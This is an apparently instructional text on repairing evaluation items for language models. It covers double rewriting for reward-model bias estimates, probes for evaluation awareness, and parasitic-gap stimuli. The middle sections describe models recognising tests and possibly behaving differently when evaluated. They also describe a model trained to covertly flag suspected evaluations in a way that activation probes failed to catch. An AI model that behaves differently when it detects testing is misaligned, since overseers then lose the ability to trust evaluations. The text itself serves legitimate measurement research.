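The single rewrite gives the wrong average effect only because all the typos were in reviews starting with a vowel. If reviews starting with a consonant had just as many, fixing them would make an opening vowel look better by the same amount, and the two errors would cancel. An evaluator who starts with equal numbers of equally messy texts with and without the attribute therefore gets some of the benefit of double rewriting from a single rewrite.

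### When the errors cancel

Reber and colleagues prove that double rewriting gives the right answer on average under two assumptions. The first is that the unintended changes don't depend on the direction of the rewrite. For example, the rewriter must be as likely to fix a typo when it adds the attribute as when it removes it, though it doesn't have to make the same changes every time. The second is that these changes raise or lower the score by an amount that doesn't depend on the attribute. They present the assumptions as sufficient and don't claim that rewriters always meet them.

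The second assumption fails if, for instance, politeness raises a score by 1 point in clean text but by only 0.2 in text full of typos. Double rewriting will give an estimate of about 1, because the rewriter has cleaned up both texts. This estimate is accurate for polished writing but too high for the typo-filled messages many patients send.

Violating the first assumption does more damage. Suppose a rewriter adds 20 words whenever it makes a reply polite, removes 20 whenever it makes one blunt, and always fixes typos. The reward model gives no points for politeness, 0.01 points for each word, and 0.5 points for correct spelling. The evaluator starts with a blunt 80-word reply full of typos. The polite version has 100 words and correct spelling, so it scores 0.7 points more than the original. Rewriting that version to be blunt again brings it back to 80 words but keeps the correct spelling,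 so it scores 0.5 points more than the original. The true effect of politeness is zero, but single rewriting estimates it at 0.7 points and double rewriting at 0.2, because double rewriting removes the error from fixing typos but not the error from changing the length.

Rewriting twice can even make an error larger. Suppose the rewriter produces polite replies of about 100 words and blunt ones of about 80, while the original replies of both kinds have 90. A single rewrite, whether from polite to blunt or from blunt to polite, creates a length difference of about 10 words. Rewriting twice compares a 100-word polite reply with an 80-word blunt one, which doubles the difference to 20.

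Both kinds of error appear in a study of politeness. Alavi, Nozari and Luangrath (2025), in *Cost Transparency of Enterprise AI Adoption*, tested whether polite prompts get shorter answers, which would cost companies less. They took 20,000 prompts that people had sent to ChatGPT and had GPT-4 Turbo rewrite each one once in the opposite tone. They dropped every pair whose prompts differed in length by more than five tokens, which left 15,961 pairs. The polite prompts that remained were still two tokens longer on average (33.5 against 31.5), and the analysis adjusted for that. Answers to polite prompts were about 14 tokens shorter.

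Alavi and colleagues read 100 of the excluded pairs and found that the larger gaps came mainly from grammatical errors that the rewriter had corrected. They concluded that the remaining pairs differed only in politeness, but many corrections change a prompt by fewer than five tokens, and pairs with those corrections would have passed the filter. About four fifths of the original prompts weren't polite, so the corrected version was usually the polite one, and some of the 14 tokens may be due to better grammar. A second rewrite would have put the corrections into both versions. The five-token limit would still have been necessary, because rewriting twice doesn't remove the words that politeness adds.

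### Tests with known answers

Reber and colleagues repeated the vowel experiment with different rates of typos. As the share of misspelled words rose, the simple comparison and the single rewrite both gave increasingly negative estimates of the effect of opening vowels. The double-rewrite estimate stayed near zero at every level. The test favours double rewriting, since fixing typos is the kind of error the method should cancel.

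In another test, they replaced the reward model with a small classifier that scores how positive a text is, and estimated the effect of length, which should hardly matter to such a classifier. They resampled about 9,000 film reviews so that the share of long reviews rose in steps from half to all among the positive ones and fell to none among the negative ones. The estimate from the simple comparison changed greatly with the mix. The single-rewrite estimate stayed fairly close to zero but drifted downwards, while the double-rewrite estimate didn't drift.

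An evaluator can use the same method when the true effect is unknown, because an attribute's effect shouldn't depend on which texts are in the sample. Reber and colleagues did this for helpfulness, using 5,148 responses in which they made helpfulness increasingly correlated with complexity. The estimate from double rewriting stayed nearly constant and was somewhat steadier than the one from single rewriting. But this check can't detect the hypothetical politeness error, because the rewriter adds 20 words to every reply it makes polite, so the estimate is too high by the same 0.2 in every sample.

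### Does length still earn a higher reward?

Reber and colleagues then applied the method to several leading reward models of the time. The simple comparison gave much larger effects than double rewriting for length, complexity and helpfulness, and smaller ones for sentiment. The researchers suggest that "length bias" in reward models may be mainly an artefact of the simple comparison. The developers of one of the models had tried to reduce the biases of another, including its preference for length. By the double-rewrite estimate, they had achieved less than it seemed, partly because there had been less bias to remove.

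In one of the paper's examples, a reward model gave 0.117 to an answer about the history of shooter games, written without capital letters. GPT-4o's longer version scored 0.155, and when GPT-4o shortened that version again, the result scored 0.147. Comparing the longer version with the original gives a length effect of 0.038, while comparing it with the second rewrite gives only 0.007, apparently because most of the gain came from tidying up the prose.

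The main results compare double rewriting only with the simple comparison, so we can't tell from them how much of the change is due to the second rewrite. Reber and colleagues report separately that single and double rewriting differ considerably. Some of that difference may come from second rewrites that failed. In one helpfulness example, GPT-4o made a summary of treatments for anxiety less helpful by reducing it to "There are pills and talking." Asked to make this helpful again, it replied with a request for more details. The original scored 0.164, the first rewrite 0.047 and the second 0.040, so single rewriting gives an effect of 0.117 and double rewriting gives −0.007. The first rewrite had removed the information that made the summary helpful, and the second couldn't recover it. GPT-4o also replied to the text instead of rewriting it in another of the eight randomly chosen helpfulness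 examples. GPT-4o is an old model, but evaluators should still run the manipulation check on the two texts they finally compare.

Later work suggests that length bias persists. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) used double rewriting to make pairs of responses that differed in length, list formatting, jargon, flattery or vagueness. They tested four reward models and three LLM judges, and collected three human judgements on each of 100 pairs per attribute. They report that models preferred the more verbose response 60.1 percent of the time, where 50 percent would mean no preference, and the list-formatted response 89.5 percent of the time. People often liked the lists too, so the reward models disagreed with them least on that attribute. For jargon and vagueness, reward models disagreed with the human majority on more than half of the pairs.

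Their illustration of verbosity also shows why length is hard to isolate. The short answer states that regular exercise improves cardiovascular health, strengthens muscles and reduces stress. The long one also mentions jogging and cycling, a minimum of 30 minutes a day and the hormone cortisol. A rewriter that lengthens an answer by adding facts will usually shorten one by cutting facts, so after double rewriting the two answers still differ in content. Some of the preference for the longer answer may be a reasonable preference for more information.

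Mathematics makes it easier to hold the content fixed, because an answer can be long or short and still be correct. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) had Llama 3.1 8B solve school maths problems and then expand its correct solutions from an average of 171 words to 477. They measured how often five reward models ranked the correct solution above an incorrect one, and length made a significant difference for all five. An older model rewarded verbosity, but several newer ones penalised it, sometimes so heavily that they ranked a concise wrong answer above a verbose right one. Fein and colleagues suggest that developers' efforts to remove the old bias may have created the new one.

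They rewrote each solution only once, but Llama had also written the originals, so the rewriter had fewer human errors to correct. However, if the rewriter introduced mistakes while expanding the solutions, the reward models would seem to penalise length when they were actually penalising the mistakes.

*Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) argues, citing many studies, that reward models' scores still correlate with length independently of quality. The findings are consistent if the simple comparison overstated a real bias. An average effect near zero can also result from opposite preferences cancelling out across reward models or kinds of answer, so "no length bias" would be too strong a conclusion from RATE.

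### The round trip as a check on the rewriter

Rewriting twice also makes it possible to check the first rewrite with no extra work. The second rewrite should restore the original attribute, so if the rewriter changed nothing else, the twice-rewritten texts should have the same distribution of scores as the originals. Reber and colleagues ran this check on chatbot responses that GPT-4o had rewritten to change their sentiment. The distribution shifted, so GPT-4o had also changed something besides sentiment that affected the reward model's scores.

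A shift is a reason not to compare originals with single rewrites. It isn't evidence against double rewriting, which is meant to handle the errors that cause the shift. The score of the review with typos changes a lot in the round trip, from −7.6 to −5.6, but double rewriting still gives the right answer.

When the scores return to where they started, this shows only that the second rewrite undid the first one's effect on the score, not that the pairs differ only in the intended attribute. The scores also return when an unintended change always accompanies the intended one. For example, the hypothetical politeness rewriter would pass perfectly if the originals had no typos. A blunt reply would go from 80 words to 100 and back to 80, and its score would rise by 0.2 and then fall by 0.2, but the polite and blunt versions would still differ by 20 words.

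Gains and losses can also cancel out across texts, so it is better to check the change for each text too. The check can't reveal a change that doesn't affect the score. This is harmless if the evaluator cares only about that reward model, but the same change may affect another model. To find out whether the polite texts are longer, for example, the evaluator has to count the words.

Some texts have no sensible opposite. When GPT-4o changed the sentiment of a neutral question about folding clothes and then changed it back, the result was a question about whether the clothes should be "annoyingly the same size" or "frustratingly square". Reber and colleagues therefore left out datasets in which the attribute often didn't apply.

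### Preventing, inspecting or adjusting for errors

Another approach is to prevent unintended changes. In *Automatically Finding Reward Model Biases*, Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy (2026) told their rewriters to leave any mistakes in the original alone. They used three models from different companies and looked for biases that appeared with all three. For example, they found that a leading reward model often preferred responses with extra spaces between the words. Agreement among the three makes one model's habits a less likely explanation, but they concede that they can't guarantee a clean separation.

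They define a pair as two rewrites of the same response, one with the attribute and one without. In practice they saved money by using the original as the version without it, since most responses didn't have the attribute. This turned the design back into a single rewrite. In *How Can Rhetoric Reward-Hack AI Reviewers?* (2026), by contrast, language models rewrote research papers in both directions on six rhetorical dimensions, such as how strongly a paper states its novelty. Both versions were written from the same original, so errors can't build up over two rewrites the way they did in the summary of anxiety treatments. The study reports how each version's score differs from the original's, a difference that includes any benefit of rewriting in general. Subtracting one version's score from the other's would cancel that benefit, under the same assumptions that RATE needs.

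Evaluators can also have an LLM judge inspect each rewrite. *RewardExplainer* (2026) used two judges to score single rewrites from 1 to 10 on how well each rewrite changed one feature and preserved the rest. One of the judges, GPT-5 mini, had also written the rewrites.

Judges may overlook changes in meaning. In *Same Change, Different Meaning* (2026), four models judged passages in which an edit had changed the meaning. They wrongly approved the edit 23 to 60 percentage points more often when it was part of a broader rewrite than when it stood alone. DeepSeek rejected a change from "often" to "always" in one sentence but approved a broader rewrite containing it, even though its explanation mentioned the change. With a checklist, three of the judges approved at most one altered passage each, but Gemma approved 19 of 80.

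In *Causal Effect Estimation with Latent Textual Treatments*, Feldman, Venugopal and colleagues (2026) accept that generated texts will differ in unintended ways and adjust for the differences statistically. They represent each text as a numerical embedding and compare texts with similar embeddings. But the embeddings also encode whether a text has the target attribute, so no text with the attribute has an embedding close to that of a text without it. They therefore remove this information from the embeddings before adjusting. In partly simulated data with known effects, this gave clearly better estimates than adjusting for the full embeddings.

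This adjustment wouldn't fix the politeness example either. If every polite reply is 20 words longer, removing everything that politeness predicts also removes the length difference, so the adjustment can't correct for it. The evaluator needs some polite replies that are no longer than the blunt ones, which means giving the rewriter a word limit and checking that the replies stay within it.

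## Conclusions that changed when the items were rebuilt

When an evaluator repairs a set of items and repeats the test, the estimated effect can reverse, disappear, persist, or newly appear or grow. Earlier sections gave examples of the first three. Racial and gender bias changed direction depending on how the same group was signalled, most of the effects in a set of medical cases disappeared when measured against matched paraphrases, and a preference for Black applicants persisted when the items were switched to strict templates.

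It is easy to get the outcome wrong by comparing significance instead of estimates. Suppose a model is 10 percentage points less likely to keep women overnight on the original clinical questions and 6 points less likely on the repaired ones, each with a standard error of 4. The first result is significant and the second isn't, so the effect seems to have disappeared. But the two estimates differ by only 4 points, and if the two sets are independent the standard error of that difference is

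√(4² + 4²) ≈ 5.7

The repair may have had no effect. To assess this, the evaluator needs a confidence interval for the difference between the original and repaired results, which is usually narrower if each repaired item has a matching original.

Evaluators are probably least likely to discover an effect that appears only after they repair the items, because few people audit their items after a reassuring result.

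### Recognising a test or its layout

Safety tests are less informative if a model can tell it is being tested and behaves better as a result. Researchers call this recognition evaluation awareness. Models sometimes mention it in their written reasoning, but they may also recognise a test without saying so. Researchers therefore use probes, simple classifiers that work from a model's activations, the numbers it computes internally as it reads a text. *Probing Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* reported that probes could separate test prompts from deployment prompts in Llama 3.3 70B, including real-world ones, and described this as a sign that current models represent the difference.

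Benchmark questions often have a fixed layout with four lettered options, while people write to chatbots in loose prose, so a probe meant to distinguish evaluation from everyday use could succeed just by detecting the layout. Devbunova (2026) tested this in *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?* with a crossed design that paired each context (evaluation or everyday use) with each format (benchmark layout or free-form text).

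Two of the four cells were easy to fill. Benchmark questions came from MMLU, ARC and GSM8K, which test knowledge, science and maths, and everyday requests came from ShareGPT, a collection of chatbot conversations. For everyday requests in benchmark format, DeepSeek-V3 rewrote the ShareGPT requests as multiple-choice questions or structured maths problems, leaving out those that suited neither format. For free-form evaluation items, Devbunova used the opening lines of conversations in MuTual, a test of reasoning about dialogue.

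Length could also have given the answer away, since the median benchmark question had 248 characters and the median everyday request 113. Devbunova sorted the benchmark questions into 30 bins by length and drew the same number of everyday requests for each bin, which left 1,076 of each with similar lengths. The other two cells were matched less closely, as the rewrites were slightly longer and the dialogue lines shorter.

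The standard probe was trained only on benchmark questions and everyday requests, as in earlier work. Another probe was trained on all four cells. The table shows the share of prompts each probe classified as evaluations, using activations from one of the later layers of Llama 3.1 8B.

| Training data | Benchmark questions | Free-form dialogue lines | Everyday requests | Everyday requests in benchmark format |
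|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two cells (standard) | 98.8% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 94.5% |
| All four cells | 98.5% | 100.0% | 0.0% | 7.2% |

A crossed design lets the evaluator estimate the effect of each attribute by averaging over the other. For the standard probe, this gives

context: ½ × [(98.8 − 94.5) + (0.0 − 0.0)] ≈ 2 points

format: ½ × [(98.8 − 0.0) + (94.5 − 0.0)] ≈ 97 points

Someone who saw only benchmark questions and everyday requests would have found a difference of 98.8 points and attributed it to context. For the probe trained on all four cells, the same calculation gives about 96 points for context and 3 for format.

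Devbunova also had DeepSeek rewrite the everyday requests in a formal, academic tone without changing their layout. The standard probe classified almost none of these as evaluations, so it was responding to the layout and not to formal language.

### A leak that hid the effect

In some of the rewrites, DeepSeek had accidentally filled in the answer to the question. With these answers in the text, the standard probe classified 55–70 percent of the multiple-choice rewrites as evaluations. After Devbunova removed the answers, the figure rose to 94–95 percent. For rewrites that were also formal in tone, it rose from 51–68 percent to 88–91 percent.

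Leakage can therefore hide an effect as well as create one. If the answers had been left in, format would have seemed a much weaker explanation than it was. A filled-in answer presumably made the rewrites look less like real benchmark questions, which leave the answer open. The probe also read activations only at the last token, where a filled-in answer might well have been.

### What the crossed data can't settle

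The 7.2 percent result calls for more caution than the 94.5 percent result. The standard probe had not been trained on any rewritten requests when it misclassified them. The other probe was trained on 80 percent of the pooled data and tested on the rest, so its training data included many of DeepSeek's rewrites, labelled "deployment". Because each cell had its own source, this probe could have learned to recognise DeepSeek's phrasing or MuTual's dialogue without learning anything about evaluation. A harder test would use free-form evaluation items from a source that was not in the probe's training data. DeepSeek should also rewrite the real benchmark questions, so that both benchmark-format cells pass through the same model.

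The MuTual lines are weak substitutes for evaluation items because each is the opening line of a conversation, without the question that made it part of a test. Nothing in such a line suggests a test, so a probe that classifies it as everyday text is arguably right. Devbunova acknowledges that some cells are approximations and that the study covers only linear probes on one 8-billion-parameter model, and doesn't claim that models lack evaluation awareness.

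It also isn't obvious that format should count as an off-target attribute. A model has no direct access to a prompt's origin, so it can recognise a test only from features such as lettered options. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues, 2026) reports signs of this in Qwen3.5-27B. The model's reasoning mentioned that it was facing a test question for 34.5 percent of MMLU items but only 7.5 percent of real user messages. A probe that flags a reformatted everyday request may therefore be detecting that the model has misclassified the request as a test.

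Researchers need to know whether the model took each prompt for an evaluation, which the prompt's origin doesn't reveal. Donnelly and colleagues trained a copy of Qwen3.5-27B to add a section sign (§) to its answer whenever it took a prompt for an evaluation, without mentioning this in its reasoning. Neither ten linear probes nor two other methods of reading activations reliably predicted the sign. The researchers had built these tools on the original model, and the extra training may have changed how the copy represents evaluations. The failure is a reason to distrust the tools, but it doesn't show that the copy's activations contained nothing to detect.

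### The follow-up on open models

In June 2026, Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues ran Devbunova's prompts through a much wider range of open models (*Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability*). They asked the models themselves to tell evaluations from ordinary use, and scored them by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen evaluation item gets a higher "evaluation" score than a randomly chosen everyday one. Random guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5.

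On 500 chat transcripts from earlier work, 24 of 37 models beat chance. The best, Qwen3 14B, scored 0.714, compared with 0.819 for people. On the crossed data, the best score was 0.622. Gemma 2 9B fell from 0.676 to 0.508 and Llama 3.1 8B from 0.644 to 0.491.

That drop can't be attributed to format alone, because the crossed data also used single prompts instead of whole transcripts and included the doubtful MuTual lines. The results within the crossed data are more convincing. Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B scored above 0.9 on evaluation items in benchmark format and near zero on everyday requests in the same format, as a model would if it classified everything in that format as a test.

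Nayan and colleagues argue that a more robust signal remains inside the models. Probes on ten Gemma models scored between 0.63 and 0.75 on the crossed data. On another set of 400 prompts, a probe on Gemma 2 9B still scored 0.98 or above when changes to the prompts lowered the model's own accuracy from 0.575 to as little as 0.338.

Both results are weaker than they look. The scores on the crossed data come from the best layer of each model, and the average over all layers was between 0.46 and 0.60. The other experiment added fixed instructions before or after each prompt and left the original wording in place. In *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt*, Noël (2026) found that a classifier that only counted words could separate the evaluation items in the same 400 prompts from the rest with an AUROC of 0.993. A probe could have stayed at 0.98 by relying on those words.

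The items used to test a probe need repair as well as the items used to train it. In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026) built probes from 16 pairs of prompts stating that the model was talking either to a real user or to an AI evaluator. This kept benchmark layout out of the training data. But they tested the probes on real user messages and questions from an honesty benchmark, which differ in much more than context. The probes scored above 0.7 at the best layer of all six models, and some of that performance may still come from format.

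### Does awareness grow with size?

Chaudhary, Su and colleagues reported in *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models* that probe scores rise steadily with size across 15 models, from 0.27 to 70 billion parameters. Another group found that scores fall as size increases. Noël showed that the choice of prompts could produce either result.

Noël wrote six introductions that present a text as an evaluation and six that present it as ordinary use. All 36 combinations contained the same tasks, and each produced a probe. Across four Qwen2.5 models, the correlation between probe score and model size was positive for 21 combinations and negative for 15, ranging from −0.988 to +0.939. For one evaluation wording, changing only the ordinary-use wording moved the correlation from +0.94 to −0.82.

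Correlations based on four models are normally too noisy to interpret. But when Noël split the test items in half, each combination gave about the same slope on both halves, so the wording did determine the trend in these models. None of the 36 combinations is clearly wrong, so researchers have to test many wordings and report the spread.

Noël could apply only one correction to the finding by Chaudhary and colleagues, and the finding held up. Choosing the best layer of each model inflates its score, and after Noël subtracted an estimate of this inflation, the correlation between score and model size fell only from 0.600 to 0.561. Noël did not rebuild the prompts. Testing the original result on new wordings would be a stricter check, but it would require running all 15 models again and has not been done.

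### A sentence with two gaps

In a dispute about grammar, researchers changed several features of the items at once, which makes it hard to tell which change mattered. In "I know who you talked with yesterday", the word "with" has no object after it. Linguists call the empty place a gap, and "who" the filler that belongs there. A gap usually can't occur inside the subject of a clause, but it can if there is another gap later on:

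"I know who John's talking to is going to annoy soon."

The sentence is about a person who will be annoyed that John talks to them. Both "talking to" and "annoy" lack an object, and "who" stands for both missing objects. If "annoy" gets its own object, as in "annoy you soon", the sentence becomes ungrammatical. The gap after "talking to" is called a parasitic gap because it depends on the gap after "annoy".

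In *Large Language Models and the Argument from the Poverty of the Stimulus*, Lan, Chemla and Katzir used such sentences in a long-running debate about whether people are born with some knowledge of grammar. If a learner with no built-in bias towards a rule can't learn it from the amount of language a child hears, children who do learn it probably have some innate help. Lan and colleagues used language models as rough stand-ins for the unbiased learner.

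They couldn't simply ask the models whether a sentence was grammatical, so they measured surprisal, which is how unexpected a word is to a model given the words before it:

S(word) = −log₂ P(word | preceding words)

A word with a probability of 1/8 has a surprisal of 3 bits, and halving the probability adds one bit. After "I know who John's talking to is going to annoy", a model that has learned the rule should assign "soon" a lower surprisal than "you".

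A set of templates produced 8,064 groups of four sentences, with either "who" or "that" near the start and either a gap or an object after the last verb. For each sentence opening, Lan and colleagues calculated

Δ = S(object) − S(adverb)

where the object is a word such as "you" and the adverb a word such as "soon". A model had an outright preference for the grammatical sentence if Δ was above zero after "who". It had a relative preference if Δ was larger after "who" than after "that". The relative measure helps with a problem that Lan and colleagues raised themselves, which is that a model may favour "you" simply because it is a very common word.

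GPT-2 had the outright preference in 5.6 percent of the groups and the relative preference in 68.8 percent. GPT-3 did best of the seven models on the outright measure, but reached only 40.9 percent. A model trained on English Wikipedia, roughly as much language as a child is exposed to in eight years, had the relative preference in 14.4 percent of groups. After retraining with some added examples of these constructions, it reached 65.5 percent. Since the model could evidently do better with richer data, Lan and colleagues tentatively concluded that ordinary language provides too little evidence to learn this rule and that children have innate help.

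### New sentences for GPT-2

In *Evaluating The Impact of Stimulus Quality in Investigations of LLM Language Performance*, Pistotti, Brown and Witbrock (2025) argued that the sentences were partly to blame. "John's talking to" can also mean "John is talking to", which gives the sentence a different structure. Other subjects, such as "Bob's decision to dance with", are complicated in ways unrelated to the rule.

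They first removed the sentences with the ambiguous "talking to" pattern, then had Gemini 2.5 Pro write ten new groups to a strict plan, with sentences such as "I know who the story about is likely to amuse soon." In a companion paper, *Exploring Gaps in the APS* (2025), they used 33 more groups written by Gemini 2.5. The table shows GPT-2's results on all four sets.

| Sentences | Number of groups | Outright preference | Relative preference |
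|---|---|---|---|
| Original templates | 8,064 | 5.6% | 68.8% |
| Ambiguous pattern removed | 5,760 | 7.0% | 72.9% |
| Written by Gemini, first paper | 10 | 60.0% | 80.0% |
| Written by Gemini, companion paper | 33 | 51.5% | 87.9% |

The filtered set is the cleanest comparison. Judging by the percentages, GPT-2 had the relative preference in about 58 percent of the groups that the filter removed and 73 percent of those it kept. The ambiguity probably lowered the overall figure, but filtering raised it by only four points. The filter may have missed some cases, since the templates included "dancing with", which is ambiguous in the same way.

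The jump in outright preference from 5.6 to 60 percent is too large to be luck, even with ten groups. But the words being compared had also changed. Lan and colleagues' sentences filled the last gap with "you", "us" or "Kim", whereas Gemini was instructed to use names such as "Anna" or "Leo". In the original sentences, the adverb was on average about 11.5 bits more surprising than the object, or roughly 2,900 times less probable. Replacing "you" with a rarer word narrows that difference, regardless of what GPT-2 has learned about gaps.

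The relative measure removes much of this problem, but ten new groups are too few to show an improvement on that measure. If GPT-2's true rate were still 68.8 percent, it would succeed on at least eight of ten groups about 35 percent of the time. Pistotti and colleagues report a significant result (p = 0.013), but it shows only that the average relative preference was above zero, not that it was stronger than on the old sentences. The companion paper's 29 successes in 33 groups are better evidence, since a rate of 68.8 percent would produce at least that many only about 1 percent of the time. Even so, the subjects, verbs and objects had all changed together.

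### Were the new sentences just easier?

Perhaps GPT-2 did better because it can more easily predict text written by another language model. *Ontological Instability and Statistical Amplification* (2026) measured GPT-2's perplexity, roughly the number of equally likely words a model is choosing between at each step. Perplexity averaged 30.2 for machine-written text and 40.0 for human-written text, a difference of about 0.4 bits per token. The difference between machine-written text and Lan and colleagues' sentences could be larger, because templates often produce odd combinations of words.

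However, general ease can't create a preference by itself, because Δ stays the same if every word becomes less surprising by the same amount. Pistotti and colleagues also ran a stricter comparison in the companion paper, measuring the same words after "who" and after "that". In sentences with both gaps, such as "The investigators know who the story about is likely to damage severely", the words following the last gap were 2.61 bits less surprising with "who" than with "that". In sentences with no gaps, the final object was 4.22 bits more surprising with "who". The rule predicts both results, and a simple difference in ease can't explain them, because Gemini wrote both versions and the measured words are identical.

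GPT-2 may still have learned the rule only partly. When only the gap in the subject was open, the final object was just 1.32 bits more surprising after "who". Pistotti and colleagues also count this as a success. But a model that had fully learned the rule would presumably still predict the later gap strongly, so GPT-2 may treat the first gap as almost enough.

A narrower version of the objection is harder to dismiss. In the first paper, Gemini was instructed to make the grammatical sentence, which has both gaps, natural and plausible, and the other three sentences in each group follow from it. If this made the grammatical sentence read especially well compared with the others, success would be more likely. This could be tested with a program that puts Lan and colleagues' vocabulary into Gemini's sentence pattern.

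GPT-2 also dates from 2019 and is far weaker than current models. Pistotti and colleagues chose it because earlier studies had used it and because newer models' training data probably contains more of these rare sentences. *Grammaticality Judgments in Humans and Language Models* (2025) found that GPT-4's judgements of English parasitic gaps were nearly perfect. Language models can clearly learn the construction, so the debate is about how much text they need. Lan and colleagues estimate that even GPT-2's training data equals about 730 years of a child's exposure to language. GPT-2's better scores therefore weaken one piece of their evidence but don't show that a child could learn the rule from ordinary speech. Retesting the Wikipedia model on the new sentences would give more direct evidence on that question.

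### Crediting the change to one flaw

To show that a particular flaw caused a result, an evaluator needs to fix one flaw at a time while keeping the model and the measure the same. Devbunova came close to this when removing the accidental answers. The model, the probe and the underlying requests stayed the same, so the rise to 94–95 percent can reasonably be attributed to the answers.

Replacing "John's" with "his" would be a smaller repair to the parasitic-gap sentences than writing new ones. "I know who his talking to is going to annoy soon" is still awkward, but "his" can't mean "he is". A separate repair would change only "you" to "Anna". Because the repairs may interact, the evaluator should test GPT-2 on the original sentences, on each repair alone and on both together. If neither repair helps much alone but the two together raise the score sharply, the evaluator shouldn't credit the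 improvement to either one.

The evaluator should also make a neutral change of similar size for comparison, such as replacing "John's" with "Bob's".

Reintroducing the flaw also helps show whether it caused the original result. If the ambiguity caused GPT-2's low scores, adding it to Gemini's sentences should lower them again. For the probe, the evaluator could fill in the answers to real benchmark questions. If accidental answers hid the effect of format, the standard probe should classify fewer of those questions as evaluations, even though they all come from tests.
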